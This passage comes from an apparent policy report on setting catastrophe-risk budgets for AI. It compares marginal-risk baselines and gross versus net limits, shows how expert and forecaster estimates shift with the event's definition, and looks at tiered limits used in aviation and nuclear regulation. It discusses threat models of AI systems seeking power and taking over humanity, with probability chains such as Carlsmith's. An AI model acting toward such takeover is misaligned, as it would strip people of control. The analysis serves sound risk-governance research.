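Other possible baselines are human performance, the technology of a fixed year such as 2023, a company's own previous model, and a competitor's model, which is the most disputed. Williams and colleagues found that, as of October 2025, at least six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, referred to comparisons with competitors' models in their safety policies. OpenAI's policy allowed the company to weaken its safeguards if it confirmed that a rival had released a similarly dangerous system without comparable protection. The company would also have to announce the change, remain more protective than the rival and judge that the overall risk would not meaningfully increase.

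If a terrorist can already get the same help from another model, one company's safeguards may protect nobody, which is a sensible argument for discounting risks that other models also pose. But Williams and colleagues point out that the terrorist may not know about the other model, may find it hard to switch, or may get more from using both. The argument is weaker still for accidents, because bad medical advice reaches more people if two companies' chatbots give it. Similarly, if two models each have an independent 1% chance of causing a loss of control, the chance that at least one does is almost 2%.

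*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) also compares models with their rivals, recommending the most intensive checks for open-weight models that exceed the best closed ones and lighter checks for those well below them. A developer could therefore move a dangerous model into the lighter category just by waiting for the closed models to improve. The framework does acknowledge that a comparison at release can't determine how much harm the model will do later.

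### How small increases add up

A baseline that includes rival models rises with every release. In a made-up series of releases, the chance of an engineered pandemic is 1% a decade without AI, each release adds 0.4 percentage points, and no release may add more than 0.5.

| Release | Total risk | Added to the previous release | Added to the world without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
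| 2 | 1.8% | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 2.2% | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 3.0% | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 5.0% | 0.4 | 4.0 |

Every release complies with the rule if the baseline is the previous release, but the second release breaks it if the baseline is fixed. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns of this pattern and notes that developers are inconsistent about which kind of baseline they use.

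A limit on proportional increases would be worse. If each release could raise the risk by 20%, ten releases could raise it from 1% to 6.2%, and twenty could raise it to 38%. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* warns that using existing models as the baseline could lead to this kind of exponential growth.

The blog post *marginal risk is bs* points out that developers can also avoid a per-release limit by taking smaller steps. If a model would break the rule by adding 0.8 points, a developer can comply by making two releases that add 0.4 each. The post also objects that nobody would accept marginal-risk reasoning elsewhere. If a laboratory has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, the existence of another equally careless laboratory doesn't make that acceptable.

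A commenter on the post gives an example in which the problem is even worse. Suppose each of three developers has an 80% chance of building a superintelligence, and whichever gets there first has a 10% chance of making it safe. The chance of catastrophe is 89.3%. With two developers it would be 86.4%, so each of the three can truthfully claim that its own participation adds less than three percentage points. Together, these increases total less than nine points. The remaining eighty or so can't be attributed to any one developer, because the others would probably cause the catastrophe anyway.

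*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a European transport rule, known by its French initials GAMAB, that requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art. The rule resembles the rival-model baseline but works better in transport because a new train often replaces an old one, whereas a new AI model adds to those already in use, and an open-weight model may remain in use for years.

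A budget should use a fixed baseline or limit total risk. A fixed baseline becomes more hypothetical every year. By 2040, forecasters would have to guess how dangerous biology would have become if nobody had built modern AI. That seems a smaller problem than losing track of total risk.

### Should catastrophes that AI prevents be subtracted?

AI may also prevent disasters, for instance by helping scientists design vaccines. A gross budget counts only the catastrophes that AI causes, while a net budget subtracts those it prevents. A hypothetical budget might let AI add at most two percentage points a decade to the risk of a pandemic that kills over ten million people.

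| | Chance per decade |
|---|---|
| Pandemic without AI | 10% |
| Pandemics that AI prevents | −4 points |
| Pandemics that AI causes | +3 points |
| Pandemic with AI | 9% |

Under a gross budget, AI uses three points and exceeds the limit. Under a net budget, it uses minus one point, so the parties could let AI add another three points of pandemic risk and still comply. The total chance of a pandemic would then be 12%.

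The argument for a net budget is that people want to avoid dying in a pandemic, whatever starts it. If the only way to meet the gross limit were to stop using AI in biology, meeting it would raise the total risk from 9% to 10%. Some established risk management accepts such trades. Ziosi and colleagues describe a principle under which a risk may be acceptable if it comes with equal or greater reductions in risk elsewhere.

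A supporter of a gross budget can answer that the parties rarely face such a stark choice. Scientists could use AI to design vaccines while companies stopped their chatbots from helping terrorists, which might bring the total down to 6%. A net budget wouldn't require the companies to do this. There is also a moral objection to a net budget, since we wouldn't let a drug company that had saved a million lives poison a thousand people. Prevented pandemics are also hard to count, so companies and governments would have an incentive to exaggerate the number.

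Separating harm from benefit is harder in cybersecurity, where the same model may find flaws for both attackers and defenders. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) defines marginal risk as the threats that AI introduces or amplifies, a gross measure that doesn't subtract the benefits to defenders. But it also studies how AI helps defenders and predicts which side will benefit more, which a regulator deciding whether to restrict such a model would surely want to know.

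The parties could adopt a net budget by accident if they define AI risk as P(E with AI) − P(E without AI), because this difference already subtracts the catastrophes AI prevents. In the pandemic example, it is minus one point. To get the gross figure of three points, they need a causal test that applies to individual events, such as material contribution.

The choice between a gross and a net limit probably matters less for extinction over a single decade, because few other threats could kill everyone that soon, leaving AI little to prevent. It matters a great deal for pandemics and cyberattacks. The parties could set a gross limit, publish the net figure next to it, and allow exceptions where the same system produces both the harm and the benefit. The exceptions would be hard to negotiate, but a purely net limit seems too easy to meet without making AI any safer.

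### Does "AI risk" only relabel existing risk?

If almost everyone uses AI, almost every disaster will involve it. Vasco Grilo raised this problem in a comment on Slattery's *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), which announced MIT FutureTech's expert survey. He wondered how much the experts' probabilities would change if the questions covered all sources of risk instead of just AI. If the probabilities barely changed, he suggested, AI might only be associated with the risks because people were building it into everything, without having increased them at all.

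Under a loose causal test, measured AI risk could rise even though nobody is in more danger. Suppose the chance of a devastating cyberattack is 10% a decade, with or without AI, but the share of attackers who rely on AI rises from 5% to 90%. If any attack that involves AI counts, AI risk rises from 0.5% to 9%. The raised-probability test avoids this problem because AI doesn't change the chance of an attack. The material-contribution test avoids it only if "material" means more than that the attackers found AI convenient.

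Grilo's comparison would be informative but not conclusive. Suppose the experts put the risk from AI at 12% and the risk from all sources at 13%. That could mean that old risks are now being labelled as AI risks, or that AI has become by far the largest danger. To tell these apart, the survey would also need an estimate of the total risk in a world without modern AI. If that were 12%, Grilo's suspicion would look right, though AI might also be causing some disasters and preventing others. If it were 2%, AI would have added most of the risk.

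The objection is strongest for financial losses and ordinary crime, which were common long before chatbots. It is much weaker for loss of control, where there was no earlier risk to relabel. Even a relabelled risk can be worth tracking, because if most attackers come to depend on AI, safeguards on AI models might stop attacks that people would once have carried out without AI. But a government would be wrong to report this as a fall in the risk added by AI, since AI had not added any risk in that case.

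## How much do estimates change with the definition?

Published estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe run from about one in a million to more than 50%. Some of this spread exists because people are estimating different events, but the evidence suggests that negotiators couldn't settle much of the argument about AI risk just by agreeing on a target event. Two people estimating the same event can differ by a factor of a hundred. Moving between the worst outcomes, such as extinction and a permanent AI takeover, typically changes one person's estimate by a factor of two to six. Moving down to an incident with fifty deaths changes that person's estimate much more.

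### Nested events

If every case of event A is also a case of event B, as with extinction and incidents with more than fifty casualties, then P(A) ≤ P(B). One person's estimates therefore can't fall as the definition gets broader. How much they rise depends on how often B turns into A:

P(A) = P(B) × P(A given B)

If a quarter of AI takeovers would end in extinction, a takeover is four times as likely as extinction through a takeover.

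Some of the candidate events can happen without one another, so we can't tell by logic alone which is more likely. A takeover might kill nobody, and an engineered pandemic might kill a billion people without changing who holds power.

The rule also applies only within one person's estimates, for one period and under one set of assumptions. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) also reports Hubinger's estimate for extinction within a decade, which was above 10%. In the most recent large survey of AI researchers, the median was 10% for a much broader event, which included severe disempowerment and had no deadline. Hubinger's estimate is higher for a narrower event because he thinks AI is more dangerous than the typical researcher does, so the two figures don't contradict each other.

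The newspaper's summary of the article also changes "within the next decade" to "this decade", which ends a little over four years after Hubinger wrote. If the yearly risk is constant, a 10% risk over ten years is equivalent to about 4% over four years.

The cleanest way to see what a definition does is to look at people who estimated several events at once.

### One person, several events

In 2023 people kept asking Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who then ran the non-profit Alignment Research Center, for the probability of "a really bad outcome". He thought the answer depended on which outcome they meant, so he published a list of estimates that year. The last column shows how much the parties would have to reduce each risk to meet a hypothetical 1% budget if his figures were right.

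| Event | Estimate | Reduction needed |
|---|---|---|
| Most humans die because of an AI takeover | 11% | 91% |
| AI systems that humans build take over | 15% | 93% |
| Most humans die, through a takeover or for other reasons | 20% | 95% |
| AI systems take over, including later ones that AI builds | 22% | 95% |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future | 46% | 98% |

The figures for deaths and for the damaged future cover the ten years after someone builds AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. Nobody knows when that period will start, so a treaty that ran from 2030 to 2040 might miss it altogether. None of the rows covers only extinction, since "most humans die" could leave billions alive.

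Every estimate in the table is far above a 1% limit, so a government that accepted them would conclude that the world was over budget whichever definition it used. The definition would still determine what the parties had to work on. If they made a takeover impossible, the risk counted under a takeover budget would fall to zero, but 24 of the 46 percentage points for a damaged future would remain. Nine of those come from deaths without a takeover, for instance in a more destructive war, and fifteen from other failures during a period of very fast change, such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments that nobody can reverse.

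The estimate also depends on the causal test. It is 11% if the parties count only deaths from a takeover, and 20% if they also count deaths from wars and terrorism that result from building AI or happen soon afterwards.

Christiano warned readers not to take the numbers too seriously. He said they had "0.5 significant figures", that he might answer the same question with 33% one day and 66% another, and that only the 15% was closely related to his job. With that much imprecision, the gap between 20% and 22% is meaningless, but the gap between 11% and 46% probably reflects the definition.

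He has since become more worried about the near future. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that he now sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". This is closest to the takeover rows, but it gives no specific probability or date, so we can't use it to update the table.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gave similar estimates in 2026. He put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%, and said he mostly agreed with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt about what would follow. Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would kill half of the people alive, on average, and would lead to extinction about 25% of the time. Together these estimates imply a roughly 9% chance that a takeover in that decade would lead to extinction, although Greenblatt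 allows 300 years for the extinction to happen. For someone with these views, a takeover budget would therefore have to allow about four times as much risk as an extinction budget to require the same level of safety.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith broke the risk into steps in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He asked whether, by 2070, people would build AI systems that plan strategically and have advanced abilities, and whether those systems would seek power in ways nobody intended. He gave each step a probability that assumes all the earlier steps have happened.

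| Step, by 2070 | Probability of the step | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems are feasible to build | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
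| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

A budget for trillion-dollar failures of this kind would start from 13.5%, and one for permanent disempowerment from 5.4%. On Carlsmith's figures, it hardly matters whether the treaty refers to disempowerment or to existential catastrophe, because he thinks disempowerment would almost always be an existential catastrophe. The choice would matter a lot to people who expect AI systems to govern well, because they would put that probability much lower.

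The chain also shows how a proxy event might work. By Carlsmith's figures, 38% of trillion-dollar failures end in existential catastrophe, so limiting the risk of catastrophe to 1% corresponds to limiting the risk of such failures to about 2.6%. But the 38% is a guess, and it ought to fall if people respond well to an early disaster. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate from about 5% to more than 10%.

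### Panels that estimated two levels of severity

Two panels also answered questions about more than one severity, which helps because any single forecaster may be unusual. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to improve predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. The participants were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-term questions. They estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe, meaning the death of over 10% of humanity within five years, and the chance that it would cause extinction, which the organisers defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive.

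| By 2100, median | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of humanity | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

The definition changes whether the estimated risk is within budget only if the limit lies between the estimates for extinction and catastrophe. With a limit of 1% by 2100, the superforecasters' medians are within budget for extinction but over budget for catastrophe. The AI experts' medians are over budget for both.

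Participants' estimates varied widely around the medians. Excluding seven people who answered zero, the lowest 5% put the probability of extinction through AI by 2100 at about one in a million or less, and the highest 5% put it at 37% or more. They all used the same definition and deadline, and had spent months exchanging arguments.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the May and June 2026 wave of the institute's current panel, which includes AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The panel estimated the chance of a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert put this at 62% by 2050 and the median superforecaster at 70%. The panel also considered a catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity within five years. For that question they had to assume either slow progress,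 which leaves AI as a capable assistant in 2030, or rapid progress, which makes it as good as the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

| Median expert | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10% of humanity killed, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Over 10% of humanity killed, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

By 2050, the smaller event is between 12 and 62 times as likely as the larger one. The comparison is imperfect because the question about the smaller event didn't specify a speed of progress. Still, no plausible mixture of the two scenarios would bring the estimates close together.

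The 62% and the 1% come from the same panel, though a government could mistake them for a dispute between alarmists and sceptics. The two estimates cover different kinds of event as well as different sizes. Forecasters most often expected the smaller disaster to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, and less often from deliberate attacks using AI as a weapon. A budget for mass-casualty misuse would therefore leave out much of the 62%.

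Members of the public gave the smaller event only a 35% chance, which counts against the idea that they exaggerate AI risk and experts play it down.

With rapid progress, the panel's median expert put the risk of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 15% from all causes and 10% from AI. In their written reasons, some forecasters argued that AI would be so involved in everything that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine, while others treated the non-AI dangers as separate. They were partly disagreeing about what "AI-related" means, so even a panel given a clear death toll can apply several definitions without noticing.

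### Can a broader definition bring sceptics and worriers together?

In 2023 the institute recruited 22 people for a study of why forecasters disagree about AI. Half were sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and half were concerned about AI, mostly experts in the field. They spent weeks reading each other's arguments, but neither group changed its estimates much. At the end, the sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 0.12%, and the concerned group's was 20%. The study counted both extinction and a collapse without recovery as existential catastrophes.

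The sceptics and the concerned group were much closer on another question, which covered the next thousand years and a wider set of severe harms: extinction, a major fall in population, or very low self-reported wellbeing. The sceptics' median estimate was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%.

The study leaves open whether a broader target event would by itself help unite the parties, because the period changed along with the definition. Some of the sceptics may have expected the same disasters as the concerned group, only centuries later, in which case the thousand-year period would explain most of the agreement. Nobody knows what the sceptics would have said about the broader harms by 2100. A treaty that lasts a few decades can't be based on agreement about a thousand years.

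It does show that some sceptics aren't optimists. They might accept a budget with a long horizon, or support preparing for slow harms, but see no reason to restrict AI companies this decade.

### When the narrower event gets the higher estimate

People sometimes give a narrower event a higher probability than a broader event that includes it. The clearest evidence comes from a late 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Each received one of three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

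| Cause and period in the question | Respondents | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| "future AI advances", within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |

The deadline lowers the mean slightly, as it should. The last row is higher than the first on both measures, but it should be no higher, because an inability to control advanced AI is only one way in which AI advances could lead to extinction or disempowerment. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because AI Impacts assigned the versions at random and the gap between the means is about 2.7 times its standard error. The 2022 survey found the same pattern with a smaller sample.

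Psychologists have also found that people can judge a specific disaster more likely than a broader category that includes it. In the early 1980s Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to estimate the probability of a flood that drowns more than a thousand people. The group asked about a flood caused by an earthquake in California gave a higher probability than the group asked about a flood anywhere in North America. A specific cause makes a disaster easier to imagine, and naming "inability to control" as the cause may do this for an AI catastrophe.

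This is awkward for a budget because the parties could narrow the definition and end up with a higher estimate. With a limit of 7%, the median researcher would consider the world compliant if the treaty covered AI advances in general, but in breach if it covered only loss of control.

The format of a question can have an even larger effect. The finding that 38% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome comes from another question in the same survey, in which they divided 100 percentage points among five long-run outcomes. On average they gave the worst one 9%. Having to leave room for good outcomes seems to lower this number. Otherwise one would expect it to exceed 16%, because the category is at least as broad as extinction or severe disempowerment and the question assumes that somebody builds AI better than humans at every task. Grace and colleagues also cite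 an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how researchers asked. Estimates were far lower when people first saw the odds of other rare events.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises the survey and describes how the headlines all turned its findings into a 5% chance that AI could "wipe out humanity". The 5% was the median estimate for extinction or severe disempowerment combined, and it doesn't show how the typical researcher would divide it between the two. Because extinction is only one of the outcomes counted, 5% is an upper limit for extinction alone, not an estimate of it.

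A more common complaint is that worried researchers are more likely to answer such surveys. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the lead researcher replies that the invitation didn't mention risk, that 95% of those who began the survey finished it, and that people who had given the topic little or no thought had the same 5% median as everyone else. This answers the complaint fairly well, but it doesn't show that the 5% is accurate. People who have barely considered a question may well pick 5% as a round number that means "unlikely".

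AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, gives the main figures. On the question about AI advances in general, the median rose from 5% to 10% and the mean from 16.2% to 18.3%. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

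The wording was the same in both years, so the definition can't explain the rise. The median doubled, but the mean rose by only about two points. Many people answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so a modest shift in opinion can move the median from one to the other.

These answers were nearly two years old by late 2026, and opinion may have changed since. In the 2024 survey, 34% of researchers said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about the next five years. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. The questions and samples differ, so the comparison is only weak evidence that opinion has changed.

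### Nearly the same event, different people

Several other groups have answered close variants of the AI Impacts question.

| Group | Date | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | Late 2023 | 5% |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | 10% |
| Leaders in AI safety and existential risk | February 2026 | 25% |
| Audience at a Harvard event on AI risk | Before the event | About 50% |

The 25% comes from a survey of people attending a summit on existential security, 59 of whom allowed the organisers to publish their answers. They estimated the chance of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The mean was 34%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The question didn't mention AI, so the estimates cover catastrophes from any cause, including nuclear war. One respondent wrote that most of their probability came from indirect effects of technology, such as a nuclear war after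 civilisation collapses.

Respondents also disagreed about what counts as disempowerment. One didn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences, after reflection, still had a major influence on it, even if people as they exist today were gone. Another put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad. A third wondered how much control most people have over their lives even now. So the 59 answers may refer to several different events.

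The selection of respondents probably matters more. The organisers invited people who work on existential risk, and few people choose to work on a risk they consider negligible. A critic of the survey also complained that the participants came largely from one intellectual circle and had been reading memos by its most prominent members.

The Harvard audience is the most extreme case. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares its answers with the researchers' answers from 2023. Before the event, the audience's median answer was in the 40–60% range and its mean was 50.5%, against 5% and 16.2% for the researchers. The question was adapted from the AI Impacts survey, but it added a remark about AI advancing "unimpeded" and offered ranges instead of a blank. Those changes, and AI's progress since 2023, may have raised the answers. But much of the roughly tenfold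 difference in medians must come from self-selection, because the audience chose to attend an event about AI risk.

Portfolio mentions a study that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main concern, and only 3% named existential risk. This is compatible with a median estimate of 10%, since someone can think a disaster has a one-in-ten chance and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. But because the results depend so much on the question, a government could find a respectable survey to support almost any level of alarm.

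### The MIT Delphi study

The most detailed recent study gives estimates for a catastrophe much less severe than extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) presents the MIT FutureTech survey whose thresholds for deaths and money imply such a low price per casualty. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025. The panel had 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed every round.

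The study covers 24 risks, from discrimination to misaligned AI. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. For each risk they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The full scale has ten kinds of harm, of which these are three:

| Level | People | Direct financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
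| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations |
| Minor | Injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or permanent authoritarian rule |

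The experts did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", companies and governments continue as they are but add no new safeguards against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm by 2030. These five had the highest average severity:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe | 95% interval |
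|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

Pragmatic mitigations lowered every estimate. Dangerous capabilities and weapons both fell to 12%, competition fell to 7%, and misaligned AI fell eight points to 9%. All 24 risks stayed at 5% or more, and five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons, centralised power, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. Saeri and colleagues argue that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable under many risk-management frameworks. But the guidelines they cite are for dams, where the concern is people drowning. A catastrophe in their study can be a financial loss with no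 deaths, which weakens the comparison.

Saeri and colleagues warn that the anchors for a given level of the scale may not be equivalent, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. An expert on fraud may have had $100 billion in mind while an expert on weapons was thinking of a pandemic. Small changes to the anchors could move individual risks above or below 10%. With mitigations, environmental harm ranked above misaligned AI, but the experts might have rated it quite differently if only deaths had counted.

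They also warn that nobody estimated the chance of at least one catastrophe, which is the figure a budget needs. It can't be calculated from the estimates for single risks, because the risks aren't independent and some of them overlap, as "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities" do. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%. The actual chance can't be below 21.5%, the figure for the highest single risk, but the study gives little help in deciding how much higher it is.

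The experts were specialists in AI risk, not people with a record of accurate forecasts. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried. Having experts rate only their own subjects may also have raised the estimates, because someone who studies disinformation, for example, usually thinks it is important.

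### What is left after the definition

Saeri and colleagues compare their results with those of forecasting tournaments, which gave a global AI catastrophe only a 0.01–0.35% chance by 2030. They note that the tournaments required about 800 million deaths, while their own study required only one million. The money threshold may matter even more. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave at most a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity by 2030, but a 25% chance of an event causing 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2031. If the 25% assumes that such an event eventually happens, as their date for even odds does, it implies about 16% overall. This is fairly close to the 21.5% in the Delphi study, which uses the same $100 billion threshold. The large differences between these estimates could therefore mostly reflect different definitions.

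That isn't true of every gap. Where the evidence holds everything else roughly constant, the effects look like this:

| Change | Held constant | Estimate multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe to trillion-dollar failure | Carlsmith, by 2070 | 2.6 |
| Most humans die in a takeover to a damaged future | Christiano | 4 |
| Extinction to over 10% of humanity killed | Tournament panels, by 2100 | 4 to 6 |
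| Over 10% killed to 50 deaths or $100 billion | Institute's experts, by 2050 | 12 to 62 |
| Slow to rapid progress | Same experts, over 10% killed by 2050 | 5 |
| 2030 to 2100 | Same experts, over 10% killed, rapid progress | 10 |
| AI researchers to the Harvard audience | Almost the same question | 10 |
| Sceptics to the concerned group | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 170 |

The sceptics and the concerned group were chosen because they disagreed, so the 170-fold difference between them overstates the typical difference between two informed people. Even so, whether the catastrophe is defined as extinction, takeover or a damaged future appears to affect the estimate less than who makes it, and no more than the period or the assumed speed of progress. Even if governments agreed on extinction, one could appoint superforecasters and report that the risk was within a 1% limit, while another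 could appoint AI safety researchers and report that it was far above the limit.

Estimates for a civilisational disaster and for an incident with 50 deaths differ so much, whoever makes them, that a sensible limit for one is useless for the other. A 1% limit by 2050 on events with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage would require the experts' estimate to fall by more than 98%. The same limit on the death of a tenth of humanity would already be met if AI progress is slow.

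Before they settle on wording, negotiators could have one panel estimate the probability of all the candidate events, using the same deadline and the same assumptions about AI progress. They could randomly assign panel members different versions of each definition. The method is inexpensive, and AI Impacts has shown that it can reveal when a definition leads people to rate a narrower event as more likely than a broader one.

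## How can catastrophes of different severity be weighed in one target?

No single limit suits both an event that kills a tenth of humanity and one that kills fifty people. Parties that care about both could negotiate separate budgets or write one target that takes severity into account. There are at least four ways to write such a target, and regulators of aircraft, reactors and chemical plants already use versions of most of them.

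### Four designs

The designs are easiest to compare using the same figures. Suppose the world faces four possible AI catastrophes over ten years, and at most one of them will happen. The probabilities are made up.

| Deaths | Chance in ten years | Chance of an event at least this deadly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30% | 33.4% |
| 2 million | 3% | 3.4% |
| 1 billion | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| 8 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |

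The simplest design is a single threshold. If D is the number of deaths and N₀ is the threshold, the rule is

P(D ≥ N₀ within T) ≤ p

With a threshold of one million deaths, the world in the table has a total catastrophe risk of 3.4%. The main weakness of a threshold is that all catastrophes above it count the same. If the chance of the two-million-death event fell from 3% to 0.4% while the chance of extinction rose from 0.1% to 2.7%, the total would still be 3.4%, although the expected number of deaths would be about twenty times higher.

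Developers can easily set a single threshold without meaning to. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* recommends that developers eventually express their risk tolerance as probability multiplied by severity, but its example is a limit of 10% a year on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Under this limit, an attack that blacks out one town would count the same as one that blacks out a continent.

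The parties could instead set a separate ceiling for each severity tier:

P(D ≥ Nᵢ within T) ≤ pᵢ for every tier i

They might allow 40% for events with at least 100 deaths, 2% for at least a million and 0.01% for extinction. The world in the table would meet the lowest of these ceilings and break the other two. The main weakness is that the limit changes abruptly at each boundary. An event with 999,000 deaths is subject only to the 40% ceiling, but a thousand more deaths would make the limit twenty times stricter. Each tier also needs to include all deadlier events. If it covered only a band of death tolls, making a weapon deadlier could bring the world back into compliance by moving the risk from a tier that exceeds its ceiling to one well below its ceiling.

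*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* calls for companies to set a maximum risk for each domain, such as biological weapons. These limits divide risk by cause rather than by severity, so each domain would still need its own tiers or weights.

A sliding limit removes the boundaries:

F(N) ≤ C/Nᵃ for every N

F(N) is the yearly frequency of events that kill at least N people, C sets the overall strictness, and a sets how fast the limit tightens as N grows. If a is 1, an event ten times as deadly has to be ten times as rare, and if a is 2, a hundred times as rare. A graph of F(N) against N is called an F-N curve, and on logarithmic axes the limit is a straight line. The weakness of this design is that C and a determine every limit from a bus crash to extinction, so a small change in a greatly changes the limit for the deadliest events.

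Finally, the parties could combine all the risks into a single index:

p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + p₃w₃ + … ≤ B

Each p is the probability of an event, w is its weight and B is the total allowed. If the weights are death tolls, the index is the expected number of deaths. The index's main weakness is that a low risk in one tier can offset a high risk in another, at a rate set entirely by the weights.

### How aviation and nuclear regulators use tiers

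Aviation authorities set ceilings according to how bad a failure would be. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began with three classes of probability in *AC 25.1309-1*, its guidance on aircraft systems: probable, improbable and extremely improbable. By the 1988 revision, *AC 25.1309-1A*, designers had to make major failures improbable and catastrophic ones extremely improbable. The current version, *AC 25.1309-1B*, also has a "hazardous" class. Sofema Aviation (2024), a training company, gives the numerical ranges for the European terms, which match the severity classes as follows:

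| Severity of failure | Required probability | Per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Remote | 1 in 100,000 or less |
| Hazardous | Extremely remote | 1 in 10 million or less |
| Catastrophic | Extremely improbable | 1 in a billion or less |

The figure of one in a billion came from dividing up a budget. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, faulty systems were causing about four accidents per ten million flight hours, and the objective for new aircraft was fewer than one. A typical large aircraft was assumed to have 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, so each was allowed a hundredth of the total, or one in a billion flight hours. The parties to an AI budget would have to divide theirs in a similar way, but without an accident record to start from or a list of failures to divide it among.

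The catastrophic tier has no upper bound, so the loss of an airliner with 100 people on board falls under the same limit as the loss of one with 500. This does little harm in aviation, because one crash can't kill millions. In an AI budget, the top tier would have to start close to extinction, or it would, like a single threshold, put catastrophes of very different severity under the same limit.

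Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) uses tiers based on radiation doses. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014) give these yearly frequencies for accidents at one facility that expose somebody outside the site:

| Dose (millisieverts) | Upper level | Lower level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–1 | 1 | 1 in 100 |
| 1–10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10–100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
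| 100–1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Over 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |

New facilities should stay below the upper level. Below the lower level, ONR doesn't consider pressing for further improvements a good use of its resources, although operators still have a legal duty to make any that are reasonably practicable. A dose ten times as large has to be ten times as rare, as under a sliding limit with a equal to 1.

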